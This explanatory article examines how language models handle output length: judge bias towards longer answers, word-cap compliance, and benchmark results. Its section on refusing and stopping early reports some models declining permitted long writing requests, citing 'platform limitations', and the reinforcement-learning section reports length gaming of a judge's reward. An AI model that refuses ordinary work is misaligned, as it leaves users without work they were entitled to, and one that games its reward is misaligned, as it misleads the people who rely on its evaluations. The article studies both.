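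AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, introduced in 2024, comes from a statistical model that predicts the judging model's choices from several factors, including length. Removing the length term gives an estimate of how often each model would win if length didn't matter.

Length-controlled scores do not fully correct for length. When Yuan and colleagues gave one version of Llama 3 8B Instruct different length limits, its score ranged from 23% to 29%. A developer who trained for the highest score would therefore still favour some lengths over others.

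### Reinforcement learning without a length reward

*How2Everything* shows the same pressure in more recent models. It trained two open-weight Qwen3 models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. A judge model checked each answer for critical failures, meaning errors or omissions that would stop a reader from achieving the goal. An answer with no critical failures earned a reward.

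The main training runs also rewarded answers for staying close to the length of a reference answer. With r as the answer's length divided by the reference's, an answer within 20% of the reference got full credit, and any other answer got

e^(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

An answer 53% longer than the reference would earn about 0.13 instead of 1. The researchers also ran the training without this reward. The reference answers averaged 97 tokens, and the scores are the percentage of answers in which the judge found no critical failure:

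| Model | Before training | Trained with length reward | Trained without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90 tokens, score 29.7 | 98 tokens, score 43.5 | 130 tokens, score 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 tokens, score 35.3 | 97 tokens, score 48.6 | 149 tokens, score 67.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher scores before training, 30.3 and 38.5.)

Without the length reward, both models wrote much more and scored much higher. The paper treats the extra score as a sign of length gaming and offers some evidence for this. In early experiments, making instructions wordier could raise their scores even when the rewrite was meant to add no information. Across seven models, answers that were 10 percentage points longer relative to the reference had about 16% better odds of passing, after controlling for topic and the number of steps and materials.

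Some of the extra words were probably useful, though. The judge fails instructions that leave out a cooking time or a temperature, and a longer answer has more room for such details. The paper reports checks by other judges only for models trained with the length reward, so it's unclear how much of the additional gain was real.

The prompt asked for a fixed number of steps, each a single concise sentence, but set no word limit. The experiment shows that a judge's approval can make answers longer, even when the prompt asks for concision in general terms. The researchers did not test whether the trained models would ignore a cap of 100 words.

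### Long defaults and broken caps

If a habit of writing at length made models break caps, the models with the longest default answers should break the most. Results from Yuan and colleagues for models of 2024 don't show this pattern:

| Model | Kind | Average words, no cap | Average words, with cap | Caps broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | open-weight | 303 | 145 | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | open-weight | 302 | 154 | 10.2% |
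| Llama 2 70B Chat | open-weight | 296 | 162 | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 282 | 180 | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | closed | 277 | 187 | 49.3% |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | closed | 223 | 158 | 17.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 219 | 183 | 37.0% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the longest answers by default but exceeded the fewest word limits. Claude 3 Opus exceeded more than a third of its limits, even though its default answers were the shortest and 42% of them already fitted, compared with 11% of Llama 3 8B's. A model can evidently learn to write long answers by default and still halve their length when asked.

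The length of a model's default answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it keeps to a word limit. A preference for long answers may still make caps harder to keep, but other parts of training can outweigh it. In this group, that seems to have happened more often with Meta's models than with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Caps as targets

Default lengths still vary a lot among newer models. In the tests for *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026), the eight models also answered with no cap. All the prompts asked for a ninth-grade reading level, no title and no first person, so the "default" here is the length of a plain short essay:

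| Model | Kind | Average words, no cap | Length under a 1,000-word cap, relative to no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 441 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 422 | 2.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 393 | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 382 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | open-weight | 373 | 1.5 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 317 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-4o | closed | 268 | 1.9 times |
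| Grok 4 | closed | 181 | 1.5 times |

All the models wrote more under a cap that almost none of their answers would have exceeded anyway, so the number seems to work partly as a target, or at least as a hint about how much the user wants. This is reasonable, since someone who allows 1,000 words probably doesn't expect 181.

Grok 4 also shows the effect in the other direction. Its answers averaged 181 words with no cap and 107 words with a cap of 200. If the cap had shortened only the answers that would otherwise have exceeded it, the average would have stayed much closer to 181.

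When a model aims near the cap, even a small error can put it over the limit. Aiming near the cap also means that a user who raises it "to be safe" gets a longer answer.

### Refusing and stopping early

Zhang and colleagues identified refusals in LIFEBench by searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "exceeds the capacity" and "platform limitations". They counted an answer with such a phrase as an outright refusal if it had fewer than 100 words and as a partial refusal if it was longer.

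Searching for phrases is a crude way to count partial refusals. The search would count a story as a partial refusal if a character says "I'm sorry", which is more likely in longer stories. It would also miss refusals worded differently. The counts of outright refusals are more reliable, because an answer of under 100 words to a request for thousands has clearly failed.

A few partial refusals appeared at 2,048 words, and the refusal rate was still under 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words the average rate was more than 10%, but it varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini refused fully or partly in nearly half of cases. o3-mini usually refused outright, while o1-mini more often apologized and then wrote an outline or an opening. Refusals also rose substantially for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama models had the lowest rates at every length.

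Refusal explains most of o3-mini's poor result at 8,192 words. Its answers were about 64% too short, averaged over English and Chinese. If nearly half of them were refusals of a few words, the others were only about 30% too short. o3-mini was the best model in the test on exact targets overall, so it is unlikely to have refused because it couldn't do the task.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is either a by-product of safety training or training that encourages OpenAI's models to decline requests for very long outputs. Both are possible, although a long story is not unsafe. Some training examples may also date from models with much smaller output limits, which would fit the excuses about the "platform".

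#### Refusal before post-training

To see whether refusal starts in post-training, Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models that had only been through pretraining. They put worked examples in the prompt to show the models how to answer, and asked for exactly 8,192 words on all 360 LIFEBench tasks:

| Pretrained model | Average length | Outright refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
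| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,090 words | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1,077 words | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 words | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 567 words | 2.9% | 18.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusing and stopping early come mainly from pretraining, and that post-training may make them worse. The average refusal rate here is about 11%, close to that of the 26 models in the main test, so refusals don't seem to require post-training.

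But the result doesn't fully rule out alignment training as a cause. Pretraining text from recent years contains many published chatbot conversations, so a pretrained model may have learned refusals that other developers' post-training produced. The worked examples may also have mattered, since short ones would encourage short answers. And no rate in the table is close to the almost 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini, which probably does reflect something in OpenAI's post-training.

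Post-training appears to reduce early stopping. At the same target, the chat version of GLM-4-9B averaged about 1,700 words, three times as many as its pretrained version. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 2,100, more than twice as many as its pretrained version. These figures are derived from LIFEBench's average deviations and don't adjust for the difference in prompts.

#### What a model can write with an outline

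Models that stop early can often write far more. In another test, Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines resembling a book's table of contents, had four models refine the prompt from them, and then asked for 8,192 words of creative writing. The table gives length scores out of 100, with the scores without an outline worked out from the reported gains:

| Model | Kind | Without outline | With outline | Average miss with outline |
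|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 6.1 | 76.4 | 9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | closed | 12.3 | 72.0 | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 1.7 | 71.9 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 9.2 | 66.6 | 9% |

These models could evidently produce 8,000 words, but they didn't plan for that many on their own. Either a learned sense of how long an answer should be or weak planning would explain this. The open-weight model and the three closed ones had the same problem, and the same remedy helped all four.

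Zhang and colleagues also recorded how likely open-weight models were to end their text when only the requested length changed. For requests of up to 2,048 words, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B assigned a lower probability to the end-of-text token when their outputs were longer. This relationship often reversed on the longest requests, so the instruction to write more had evidently stopped working as it did at shorter lengths, although the researchers describe the test as exploratory.

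### What developers publish about length

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the first version of the company's guidelines for model behaviour, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. These three aims can conflict. Read literally, the line tells the model to be thorough only within the limit, so under a 100-word limit, an incomplete answer of 100 words would be better than a complete one of 150. However, "length limits" could mean the service's maximum output as well as a word count in the user's prompt.

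A later version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, covers the models behind the company's products, including those available through its API. Most tests of word limits use the API, so the guidelines apply to the models that researchers measure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", which the company can train towards and evaluate against. The guidelines don't describe what the models reliably do.

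Behaviour fell far short of the target on requests for long outputs. A model that refuses to write 8,192 words is not being thorough or respecting the length the user set.

According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 told the model to answer very simple questions concisely and complex or open-ended ones thoroughly. The sentence they quote makes no exception for a user who wants a complex question answered in 50 words. They knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

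The maker can also change a closed model's system prompt between two tests, so the tests could show different default lengths even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Differences between closed and open-weight developers

If alignment strategy explained why closed models keep to limits better, the makers of closed models should be better at curbing the tendency towards long answers. The default lengths from November 2026 slightly support this. With no cap, the four closed models average 316 words and the four open-weight models 378. But Grok 4 accounts for most of the difference, and without it the closed average is 361. Under the 1,000-word cap, the closed models expanded their answers more, by an average factor of 1.8 compared with 1.5 for the open-weight models.

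Two closed models refuse most often and an open-weight family refuses least, so refusals would tend to favor open-weight models. Refusal rates vary mainly by maker, and refusals affect requests for thousands of words, where closed models have no clear lead. Closed models do have a large lead on the very short exact targets in WISE, but a general preference for long answers is a weak explanation for it, because answers to prompts with the plain wording were more often too short than too long.

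Developers of both closed and open-weight models also try to limit length. OpenAI asks for efficiency in its guidelines, and Moonshot penalized Kimi K2 for exceeding a token budget. Researchers can more easily study how well such measures work if the model is open-weight, particularly if its developer releases versions from several stages of training.

*How2Everything* tested five OLMo models in this way, each before and after post-training. The prompts differed slightly but asked for the same concise steps. Post-training lengthened the four larger models' answers by only 5% to 7%, for example from 95 to 101 tokens for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, and shortened the smallest model's answers. At least in this family, ordinary post-training evidently need not add much length when the instructions about format are clear.
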